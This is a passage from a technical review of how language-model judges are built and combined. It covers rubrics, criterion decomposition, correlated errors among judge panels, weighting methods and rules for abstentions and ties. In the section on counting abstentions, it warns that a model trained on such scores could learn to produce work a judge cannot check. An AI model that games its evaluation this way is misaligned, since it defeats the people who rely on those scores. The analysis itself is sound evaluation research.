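| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |

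The single rubric had the smaller error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Its advantage was largest on the harmful requests, where the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods don't overlap for any judge. The labels there come from three people who each decided whether the chatbot had carried out the request, and the score is the number who said yes. A weighted sum over nine subcriteria probably gives partial credit for qualities that had little to do with that decision. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the weights fitted the synthetic answers too closely, so this result is weak evidence about how equal weights would have done.

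The three exceptions are all on biology, where the rubric awards one point per item, so adding up items copies how the rubric is scored. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two mini models improved with the list of items, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric. Haiku's improvement is probably real, since its two confidence intervals barely touch. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble with many items in one prompt, which fits the results for weak judges and whole-rubric calls. However, the list of items did worse with all five judges on the DNA orders.

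The report's significance tests compare each method with a weaker model that used the single rubric, not with the other methods. The weaker model was Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading, on the harmful requests and GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders. On the harmful requests, error was 21 to 26 points lower than Prometheus 1's when the five judges used the single rubric, and 11 to 17 points lower when four of them used criteria decomposition. Much of either reduction may be due to the better models.

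On the DNA orders, the single rubric gave a significant reduction of 8 to 9 points with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o. The report finds no significant effect for the list of items, but it corrects for its 20 comparisons twice, in both the p-values and the threshold. After a single correction, the list of items also significantly beats the baseline with GPT-4o (p = 0.043).

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest considering the list of items for small models or long lists. The evidence against criteria decomposition is strong on the harmful requests and moderate on the essays. The evidence on the list of items is mixed. None of the five judges is a recent model.

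### Relevance labels from four criteria

Developers of search systems need labels for how relevant a passage is to a query. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) had a model grade each passage from 0 to 3 on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, with a separate call for each criterion. In a fifth call, the model used the passage and the four grades to choose a final label, also from 0 to 3. In a second version, a program added up the grades and converted the total into a label.

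They wanted labels that rank search systems in the same order as human labels do. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing the order of every two systems, and it equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The table compares UMBRELA, an existing method that asks for an overall label in one prompt, with the five-call version:

| Judge | LLMJudge | TREC 2020 | TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.868 → 0.924 | 0.717 → 0.867 | 0.862 → 0.923 |
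| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.931 → 0.952 | 0.870 → 0.871 | 0.894 → 0.871 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.946 → 0.952 | 0.911 → 0.927 | 0.869 → 0.856 |

The criteria helped the smallest model on all three datasets, while the two larger models improved little or got worse. The smallest model's gain may come partly from a weak baseline, because UMBRELA's prompt was designed for the much larger GPT-4o. With a simple yes-or-no question about relevance, FLAN-T5-large scored 0.912, 0.861 and 0.875, only 0.012, 0.006 and 0.048 below its scores with the four criteria.

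Letting the model combine the grades gave a better ranking than summing them in six of the nine judge-dataset pairs and a worse one in two, though most of these differences were small. A single criterion could also do as well as all four. With LLaMA-3-8B on LLMJudge, topicality alone reached 0.955.

Rankings can be nearly right even when most of the labels are wrong. On LLMJudge, only 39% of LLaMA-3-8B's labels matched the human labels exactly, and agreement on which passages were irrelevant had a kappa of just 0.3. When the model's label was off by two or more levels, it was too high 92% of the time. Much of this bias cancels out when every system benefits from it and the scores are averaged over many passages, but not when a developer uses each verdict separately, for example as a reward in training.

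### Checklists for pairs and for single answers

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested checklists on both kinds of task. GPT-4o used six methods to write yes-or-no questions for each request. Eight judges then answered the questions and gave a final verdict, so the judge model determined how much each answer counted. In the comparison without a checklist, the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

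The 885 pairs came from LLMBar, and in each pair one answer follows the instruction better. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. In *REIFE*, questions tailored to each instruction also helped slightly on the same dataset.

The researchers also tried using checklists selectively, asking for an overall verdict ten times and turning to the checklist only if the replies disagreed often enough. This made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. The 20 included all six checklist types with GPT-4o, while four of the other judges showed no significant difference with any type. For several judges, selective use was more accurate than using a checklist every time, so the checklist must have replaced some correct verdicts with wrong ones.

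On single answers, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. The test used 250 answers to detailed instructions from InFoBench, and experts had scored each answer from 1 to 5. For every judge, some checklists did better than no checklist and others did worse. These results are weak evidence that checklists don't help with single answers, because the sample was small and the experts agreed only moderately with each other. On LLMBar, human annotators agree more than 90% of the time, which makes an improvement easier to detect.

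Bad questions were also hard to recognise by reading them. Furuhashi and colleagues removed questions one at a time from the checklists that had moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from the human ones. Removing a question improved the match with human scores in about 40% of cases, usually by very little. They read the questions that had done the most harm and found more than 85% of them reasonable. Many resembled questions that people had written for the same task.

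### Qualities that no criterion names

A set of narrow judges can't assess a quality that none of its criteria covers. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists this rubric fault as "Missing Criteria", meaning that the request implies a checkable requirement that no criterion covers.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A user wants a Total column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. The rubric asks whether the column exists, whether the totals are right and whether the other sheets are unchanged. One solution uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values, which will be wrong as soon as someone edits the sheet. Three judges that each check one question would find no difference between the solutions, but a holistic judge might notice that only the formulas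 will stay correct.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured how much harm a missing criterion can do. They invented 12 cloud computer systems with known security weaknesses and wrote correct and flawed reports about them. A judge read each report alongside an inventory of the system, and the report passed only if it met every check. With six hand-written checks per system, the judge passed 97% of the correct reports and caught all 60 reports with the kinds of flaws the checks covered. It caught none of the 12 reports that left out a real weakness that whoever wrote the checks hadn't foreseen.

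An overall verdict doesn't solve this problem by itself. When Asgari and colleagues asked for a free-form verdict, Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that left out one of the main weaknesses, and Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. Their prompt didn't mention completeness, whereas Zhang's holistic prompt did.

One way to catch omissions is to add an open-ended question to the rubric. After a model had seen 36 reports with pass-or-fail labels, it added a check on whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory. The revised rubric caught all 12 omissions, and none of the checks added at this stage failed a correct report. Like Zhang's reference-side judge, this check works because the inventory shows the judge what a complete report would contain. Without such a reference, the judge has to work out for itself what is missing. However, when Opus 5.5 reviewed the systems' rubrics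 without labels, it removed the open-ended question from nearly all of them as too vague, and the share of omissions caught fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

Hasanbeig and colleagues look for missing criteria by comparing several solutions to the same task and finding differences that the rubric ignores. On 27 spreadsheet tasks where solutions from three models led to a rubric repair, the share of required corrections that the rubric covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric and 4 made it worse. A judge that compares two answers already sees some of these differences, since an omission in one answer is easier to notice when the other includes the missing content.

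Adding criteria has its own cost, which depends on how the verdicts are combined. Asgari and colleagues tested general checks for faithfulness on 160 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked statements that the source didn't support:

| What the judge does | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Applies 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
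| Applies 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Applies 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

An answer had to pass every check, so each added check was another chance to reject a good answer. If ten checks each wrongly failed 5% of good answers, independently of one another, about 60% of good answers (0.95¹⁰) would pass all ten. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers.

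A majority vote avoids this problem, because one mistaken objection isn't enough to reject a good answer. But it would also have passed the reports with an unforeseen omission. The open question that caught them was one of about eight checks, and a report that passed the other seven would have passed the majority vote.

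## How far the votes repeat one another, and whether fitted weights do better

A majority can correct a mistaken vote only if most of the other votes don't share the mistake. Researchers have measured how often votes share mistakes, but mostly for panels of different models and much less for one model judging several criteria.

### Different models asked one question

Kohli had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by the effective-votes formula the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. Five votes would already have been worth 1.96.

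Kohli also simulated a majority vote in which each model kept its accuracy on easy, medium and hard items but made its mistakes independently of the others. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those unanimous answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the mistakes had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

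The result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used for SESSE:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
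| Better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single model matched the panel on one task and beat it on three. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the labels to identify the best model, and a developer without labels might pick a worse one. On MNLI the average model was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a model picked at random.

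Using models from different developers did little to make the errors more varied. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes. People repeat one another less, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three sentence tasks.

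More recent models show the same pattern. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, inserted an advertisement at one of four places in a chatbot's answer and had people compare the versions on six questions, such as which reads more naturally and which they prefer overall. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted whether the human reply favored one version, favored the other or was a tie. When the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label, the majority vote was right 47.87% of the time and the best single model 48.14%. Without the label, the figures were 50.43% and 50.32%. The margin of error on each model's score is about 1.6 points, so there was no detectable difference between the vote and the best single model.

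The models shared a bias that voting can't remove. When advertisements were labelled, all eight favoured placing them at the end of the answer, as people did, but much more strongly. Training on human judgments helped more than adding judges. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reached 50.54% and 55.76% after Ai and colleagues trained it on other comparisons from the same dataset.

Both studies tested panels in which different models answered the same question. Narrow judges built on one model share all their training, which should make their errors more alike than a panel's, but they also answer different questions, which should have the opposite effect. Results from panels can't show which effect is larger.

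### One model asked about several criteria

Ai and colleagues had each model answer all six questions in one call, so its verdicts on single criteria can be compared with its own overall verdict. The table shows how often the two picked the same version when the advertisement had no label, leaving out ties:

| Judge | Naturalness | Helpfulness | Appropriateness | Likelihood of a click | Visibility of the advertisement |
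|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 97% | 75% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 37% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 94% | 98% | 64% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 31% | 12% |

Verdicts on naturalness, helpfulness and appropriateness nearly always agree with the overall verdict. For GPT-5.4, which rarely called a tie on them, all three must have matched the overall verdict on at least about nine pairs in ten. Three votes are a majority of five, so a vote over the five criteria would have returned GPT-5.4's overall verdict on nearly every pair, and a developer could have asked for that verdict directly.

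The halo effect is probably not the main cause, since people's answers overlapped just as much. The two versions differ only in where the advertisement appears, and an advertisement that interrupts the text is worse on all three criteria. When the advertisement carried a label, though, the models' votes repeated one another more than people's did. People's answers on helpfulness then matched their overall preference only 82% of the time, compared with 93% to 100% for the eight models.

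People usually prefer the version with the less visible advertisement, so a vote for the more visible one is usually a vote for the worse answer. A fitted formula could give the visibility criterion a negative weight, but an equal-weight majority counts its vote like any other.

The criteria overlapped even more in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests on which a judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's. In a single call, each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. When the judges assessed correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models hardly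 changed.

These correlations probably overstate how redundant the votes are on a typical pair. The answers came from models as unequal as GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that writes near-nonsense loses on every criterion, but the criteria should disagree more often when the answers are of similar quality.

Feuer and colleagues also tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its five criterion scores, using a formula that could weight, square and multiply them. The formula left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 87% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. They conclude that the judges didn't follow the rubric, but the prompt told the judges to reconsider the weights for every request, which no single formula can reproduce. Also, 13% to 21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores could not be read from its replies and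 were recorded as "no preference", which must have added noise.

GPT-4o-mini had almost no unreadable replies, so its 26% is harder to dismiss. Its overall verdicts depended on something besides its five criterion scores, or at least besides one fixed way of combining them. Counting criterion votes would discard that influence, which helps if it was bias and hurts if it was good judgment about the particular request.

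In Sunkavalli's newer essay scores, from August 2026, the correlation between skill scores varies widely from judge to judge. With all five skills scored in one call, a judge's average correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the human marks. The part of this correlation that Sunkavalli counts as halo ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The six Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest halo values, all at or below 0.22, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest. By the effective-votes formula, five votes would be equivalent to 3.1 independent ones at a correlation of 0.15 and 1.7 at 0.49. Choosing a different judge model may therefore reduce repetition as much as making separate calls does.

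These are all correlations between scores or verdicts. None of the three studies measured how often one model's criterion votes go to the worse answer together, which determines how much a majority vote helps. The closest evidence is the small benefit of extra questions in SESSE, and it is indirect.

### What fitted weights add

If votes differ in value, a developer with some labelled examples could fit a weight for each judge instead of counting all votes equally. This hardly helped on Kohli's panels. Weighting each model by its accuracy on labelled items raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and left the other three tasks unchanged. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from how the judges agree, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI. A method that also accounted for correlations between judges did better on RewardBench but fell below the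 plain majority on AlphaNLI. The models were about equally accurate on MNLI and made many of the same mistakes, so weighting them differently could improve the result only slightly.

Criteria differ more in importance than those models did in accuracy, which gives fitted weights a better chance. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested this with ten narrow judges, each of which scored answers from 0 to 4 on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. The 2,000 prompts and answers came from the dataset UltraFeedback. The researchers used 80% of them to fit the formulas and the rest to test how much of the variation in preference scores each formula explained:

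| How the scores are combined | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Best single criterion | 35.3% |
| Plain mean of ten | 49.8% |
| Plain mean, rescaled by linear regression | 54.4% |
| A fitted curve for each criterion, added up | 57.5% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

The linear version seems not to have had a separate weight for each criterion. Sprejer and colleagues describe it as a regression on the plain mean, which can only stretch the mean and shift it up or down. That brings predictions closer to the preference scores but never changes which of two answers comes out ahead, so the linear version and the plain mean are equivalent for pairwise judgments. Treating the criteria differently added at most another 3.4 points, a small gain given about 160 training examples per criterion, far more than Dawes' rule of thumb requires.

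The single judge in the table assessed only one quality, while the preference scores were meant to reflect everything about the answer. The experiment didn't include a holistic judge, which might have done much better than 35.3%, so the table doesn't show that ten judges beat a holistic one.

Llama 3.1 405B, rather than people, supplied the preferences. It scored each answer while playing one of 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive. Language models may share tastes that people don't, so another model's scores could be easier to predict from the judges' scores than human ones. But the task was also unusually hard, because the researchers picked a character at random for each answer and the formula didn't include which one. When they used the average score of all 14 characters instead, the fitted curves explained 69.5%.

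Unlike equal weighting, fitting can also give too little weight to a criterion that rarely applies but matters most when it does. Harmlessness was among the criteria that contributed least to the fitted predictions, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning. A likely reason is that few ordinary requests invite a harmful answer, so harmlessness rarely explains why one answer scores higher than another.

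### Separating quality from shared bias without labels

Fitted weights need labels. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to correct for shared bias without them. If several judges all favour long answers, their scores rise together when an answer is good and also when it is merely long. A plain average treats both as quality. CARE tries to tell them apart from the way the scores vary together:

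1. Put the scores in a table with one row per answer and one column per judge. Then compute the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shows how closely any two judges' scores are linked after allowing for all the other judges.
2. Split this matrix into a difference, S − L. S consists mostly of zeros and records direct links between particular judges. L has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors, each affecting many judges, can account for it.
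3. Extract the hidden factors from L. Treat the strongest as quality and the others as shared biases.
4. Weight the judges according to how strongly the quality factor affects their scores.

This version, CARE-SVD, assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. A second version, CARE-Tensor, suits yes-or-no labels and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores should be independent of one another for any given combination of quality and bias. It uses the way the three groups' scores vary together to estimate what scores each combination produces, then calculates the probability that an answer is good.

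The result depends on the third step, because no factor in the scores is labelled as quality. If the judges agree more about length than about merit, CARE-SVD will keep length and discard merit. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when this is a risk.

They tested CARE with 11 to 20 small open models, all of which answered the same question. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error every time. The largest improvement they report, 26.8% on UltraFeedback, is relative to a majority vote. Relative to a simple average of the same scores, it is 9%. On the five preference datasets, the judges gave each pair a score from −3 to 3, and the methods chose the human-preferred answer this often:

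| Dataset | Majority vote | Simple average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat both the simple average and the majority vote on all five datasets, while CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three. The simple average also beat the majority vote on all five, by 0.8 to 8.3 points. Averaging needs no labels or extra model calls, only a score from each judge for how strongly it prefers an answer. This partly supports the conclusion from Dawes' work that a combination rule should use the size of each preference as well as its direction.

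The comparison leaves out the best single model, which outperformed the panels in Kohli's tests. Kohli argues that methods like CARE have the same limit as other ways of weighting votes, but didn't test CARE. Small models with large, varied biases probably give such a method more to correct than nine strong models that make the same mistakes.

CARE may also work poorly on criterion scores from one model. The strongest factor those scores share could be the model's general impression of the answer, with all its biases, and CARE would then treat this halo effect as quality. In their closest test, Zhao and colleagues added narrow judges to a panel of models. Each narrow judge was a short program that checked one dimension, such as structure, readability or safety. With eight of these programs added, CARE's error was 15.2% lower than that of a majority vote, but the researchers had used labelled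 data to pick the eight.

### Equal votes when every question is about correctness

Equal votes worked fairly well in *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025). One model writes 16 answers to a question, several checkers each approve or reject every answer, and the answer with the most approvals wins. Each checker is either Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o-mini, prompted to check an aspect such as mathematical correctness or logical soundness in a particular way, such as going through the answer step by step. The researchers created 20 checkers and used practice questions to choose a subset for each subject.

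They compared this with two other ways of choosing among the 16 answers. One takes the most common final answer, and the other uses a reward model, a model trained to score answers. The table shows average accuracy over eight answer-writing models:

| Questions | Aspect checkers | Most common answer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 62.1% | 59.0% | 59.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.2% | 58.6% | 57.8% |
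| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.3% | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.3% | 68.0% | 73.4% |

The checkers beat the most common answer in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and subject, and beat the reward model in 21. They helped least with the strongest answering model, GPT-4o, where they never beat the most common answer. They still raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH from 68.3% for a single answer to 76.3%, even though both checking models were weaker than GPT-4o.

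These questions suit voting much better than most pairwise judgments do, because each has a right answer and most of the checks concern whether the candidate has reached it. The votes are therefore about nearly the same fact, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

Using different checkers added little over asking one checker repeatedly. When Lifshitz and colleagues replaced their chosen set of checkers with the same number of calls to the single best one, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. On GPQA, where they tested just 100 questions, the difference ranged from 8 points in favour of different checkers to 6 points against. In Branch-Solve-Merge, most of LLaMA-2-70B's improvement likewise came from repetition.

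Adding checkers could also lower accuracy. When all 20 voted instead of the chosen subset, accuracy fell in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 4 points, and stayed the same in the other. Choosing a subset of checkers is a crude form of fitted weighting, since it gives some checkers a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero.

A checker whose criterion doesn't apply to a problem can still vote for a wrong answer. In one example from the study, five checkers assessed an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and three found the mistake. One of the other two was assigned to check unit conversions. The problem contained no units, so this checker found nothing wrong, and because it could only approve or reject, it approved the solution.

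## Abstentions and ties

The unit-conversion checker approved a wrong solution because it had no way to abstain. Allowing abstentions solves that problem, but the system then needs rules for counting them and for handling ties among the remaining votes. These rules can change which answer wins and how accurate a method appears.

### What an abstention can mean

A narrow judge may reply NA because the criterion doesn't apply, because the two answers are equally good on it, or because it can't tell which is better. An NA alone doesn't show which reason applies, and the reason affects how the pair should be decided. Suppose a pair of answers gets one vote for A and four NAs. If the other four criteria don't apply, A is better on the only one that does and should win. If the answers are equal on all four, A is only slightly ahead. If the judges couldn't tell on any of the four, most of the comparison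 is undecided, and the pair should probably go to a stronger judge or a person.

SESSE uses one reply, NA, for all three cases, but Lee and colleagues read many NAs as a sign that the answers are similar. Some of the pairs they class as semantically equivalent may therefore be ones where most questions didn't apply. A separate reply for "equal" would have distinguished these pairs from equivalent ones without extra calls.

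In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) recommends distinguishing four results: not met, not applicable, uncertain and check failed. A check fails, for example, when the judge quotes a passage as evidence and a program can't find it in the answer. Nagl treats this as a fault in the grading system that should lead to another run, an abstention or a human decision, but never to a lower grade. Similarly, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the evaluation software Inspect marks a sample as unscored and records that the grader failed if it can't extract a grade from the judge's reply. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, unreadable replies counted as "no preference", which made technical failures look like judgments that two answers were equal.

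Judges also abstain when they shouldn't. CHARM-100, the set of chatbot conversations made for Autorubric, has a criterion for how specific a reply is, with an NA option for questions that don't call for concrete recommendations. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash chose NA for 16 of the 100 conversations, while the reference labels marked nine as NA. Only six conversations were NA in both, so ten of the judge's 16 abstentions removed a criterion that should have counted.

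### Four ways to count an abstention

Autorubric scores one answer at a time. It adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets, subtracts penalties for errors, and divides by the total weight of the positive criteria. It has four strategies for criteria that the judge can't assess:

- SKIP leaves the criterion out of both the points and the maximum.
- PARTIAL awards a set share of the criterion's weight, such as half.
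- ZERO presumably gives the criterion a value of 0.
- FAIL treats the criterion as failed.

ZERO and FAIL should have the same effect except on criteria that penalize an error, where ZERO would waive the penalty and FAIL would apply it.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a company's accounts with a chart, and the chart doesn't reach the judge. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
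|---|---|---|
| States the profit correctly | 4 | Met |
| Explains why the profit changed | 2 | Not met |
| The chart matches the figures | 2 | Can't assess |
| The chart has a misleading axis | −1 | Can't assess |

The same verdicts then produce four different scores:

| Strategy | Points | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIP | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| PARTIAL (half) | 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 8 | 0.56 |
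| ZERO | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| FAIL | 4 − 1 = 3 | 8 | 0.38 |

With a pass mark of 0.6, the answer passes only under SKIP, which is Autorubric's default. If the judge had seen the chart and found that it didn't match the figures, the answer would have scored 0.50 at best. Under SKIP, the answer therefore scores higher with an unreadable chart than with a wrong one, and a model trained on such scores could learn to produce work that the judge can't check. FAIL removes that incentive, but it would be unfair if the user had never asked for a chart. The right strategy depends on why the judge abstained, so a developer who records every abstention as NA can't choose the strategy case by case.

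Even when a criterion doesn't apply, leaving it out can distort the score. Nagl describes a law exam in which question A carries four points and question B six, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who gives a well-argued no can earn at most four points. Counting B in the total limits this student to 40% for a legitimate solution, while leaving B out allows a full score for much less work than other students had to do. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for comparing the two routes.

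Dropping NAs from a pairwise vote corresponds to SKIP, and giving each answer half a vote per NA would correspond to PARTIAL. The half votes raise both totals equally, so the winner stays the same but its share of the vote shrinks. If A has two votes, B has one and seven criteria are NA, A has 67% of the votes cast but only 55% after the half votes are added. The smaller share matters if the developer requires more than a bare majority.

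### Requiring more votes or a clearer majority

A few stray votes can decide a case when most replies are NA, as with SESSE's near-identical answers. Majority voting gives the same verdict for a 1–0 win with nine abstentions as for a 10–0 win. If each vote is right 70% of the time, a verdict that rests on a single vote is also right 70% of the time.

A developer can require a minimum number of votes, a minimum share of the votes for the winner, or both, and call the pair a tie otherwise. A minimum share isn't enough by itself, because if all but one of the judges abstain, the single remaining vote is unanimous. A minimum number of votes isn't enough either, because a result of 11 to 10 could still pass.

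Stricter rules lower coverage but raise accuracy. The table shows this for five votes that are each right 70% of the time on average. The middle columns assume the votes are independent, while the last two use the earlier example of straightforward and misleading pairs, in which votes share mistakes.

| Votes that must agree | Independent: pairs decided | Independent: right when decided | Shared mistakes: pairs decided | Shared mistakes: right when decided |
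|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 83.7% | 100% | 78.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 56% | 94.5% | 71% | 84.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 98.6% | 30% | 88.6% |

Requiring agreement helps much less when the judges make the same mistakes, because they can agree on the wrong answer. In this example, 11% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

The higher accuracy also applies only to the decided pairs. If the developer settled the undecided pairs by coin flip, requiring four independent votes out of five would lower accuracy over all pairs from 83.7% to 74.9%. A strict rule is worthwhile only if the developer has a better way to settle those pairs or can leave them undecided.

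Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, tested such rules on a panel of five small models. The models compared summaries of researchers' expertise that another model had written from the abstracts of their papers. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the verdicts updated an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If too few verdicts agreed, the pair counted as a draw. The 20 researchers also ranked the summaries of their own work. The average rank correlation between their rankings and the panel's was:

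| Agreement required | Correlation with the researchers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.66 |
| 75% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| No threshold, every verdict counts | 0.82 |

Strict thresholds made the ranking worse because they turned many comparisons into draws, discarding verdicts that still carried some information. If 80% of the verdicts favour one summary, counting every verdict gives it a net lead of 60 percentage points, while a 90% threshold discards the comparison. The correlations varied a lot between researchers, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance, but the drop from 0.83 to 0.65 probably isn't.

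A ranking combines many comparisons, so a weak verdict in one can still help. When a developer acts on each verdict separately, no other comparisons can correct a mistake, so a threshold makes more sense. Braun and Forell had several models answer the same question, so the best threshold may differ when the votes are on different criteria.

### SESSE's accuracy with the ties included

SESSE's reported accuracy excludes tied pairs, but a developer who needs a winner each time has to settle them somehow.

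Lee and colleagues' table gives enough information to calculate accuracy over all 1,000 pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, SESSE decided 96.5% of pairs and was right on 93.3% of those it decided. If a coin flip settles the other 3.5%, SESSE's accuracy is 0.965 × 0.933 + 0.035 × 0.5, or 91.8%. Of the figures below, Lee and colleagues report the tie rates and the column that excludes ties, and the rest are calculated in this way.

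| Judge | Pairs tied | Holistic, all pairs | SESSE, ties excluded | SESSE, ties settled by coin | SESSE, ties passed to holistic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Flash Lite | 2.6% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.3% | 69.1% | 66.3% | 62.8% | 66.4% |

The change is largest for Qwen2-VL-7B, which tied most often. With this model, SESSE trails the holistic judge by 3.5 points on the decided pairs and by 6.3 points over all pairs. With all three models, the holistic judge is more accurate on the full set than SESSE is on the pairs it decided, so abstaining gives SESSE no advantage over the holistic judge.

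Ties also affect comparisons with other systems. Lee and colleagues put SESSE with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 93.3%, in the same range as RISE-Judge-32B, a model trained specifically to judge, at 92.7%. The 93.3% excludes ties. With coin flips for ties, SESSE scores 91.8% and ranks below RISE-Judge-32B, though the difference is small either way for a test of 1,000 pairs.

Passing ties to the holistic judge is better than flipping a coin and requires one more call for each tied pair. SESSE still can't match the holistic judge this way, because its votes are less accurate than the holistic verdict on the pairs without ties.

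### Ties as a warning

A tie could be useful even if voting is less accurate overall, because it may identify a pair that is hard to judge. The holistic judge's accuracy suggests that this works with the two Gemini models:

| Judge | Holistic accuracy, decided pairs | Holistic accuracy, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 69.5% |
| Flash Lite | 88.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.7% |

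The figures for tied pairs come from only about 35 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26 for Flash Lite, but a drop as large as 25 points is unlikely to be chance. Lee and colleagues say that tied pairs are harder for all three models, though the drop for Qwen2-VL-7B is only three points over about 213 ties and could easily be chance.

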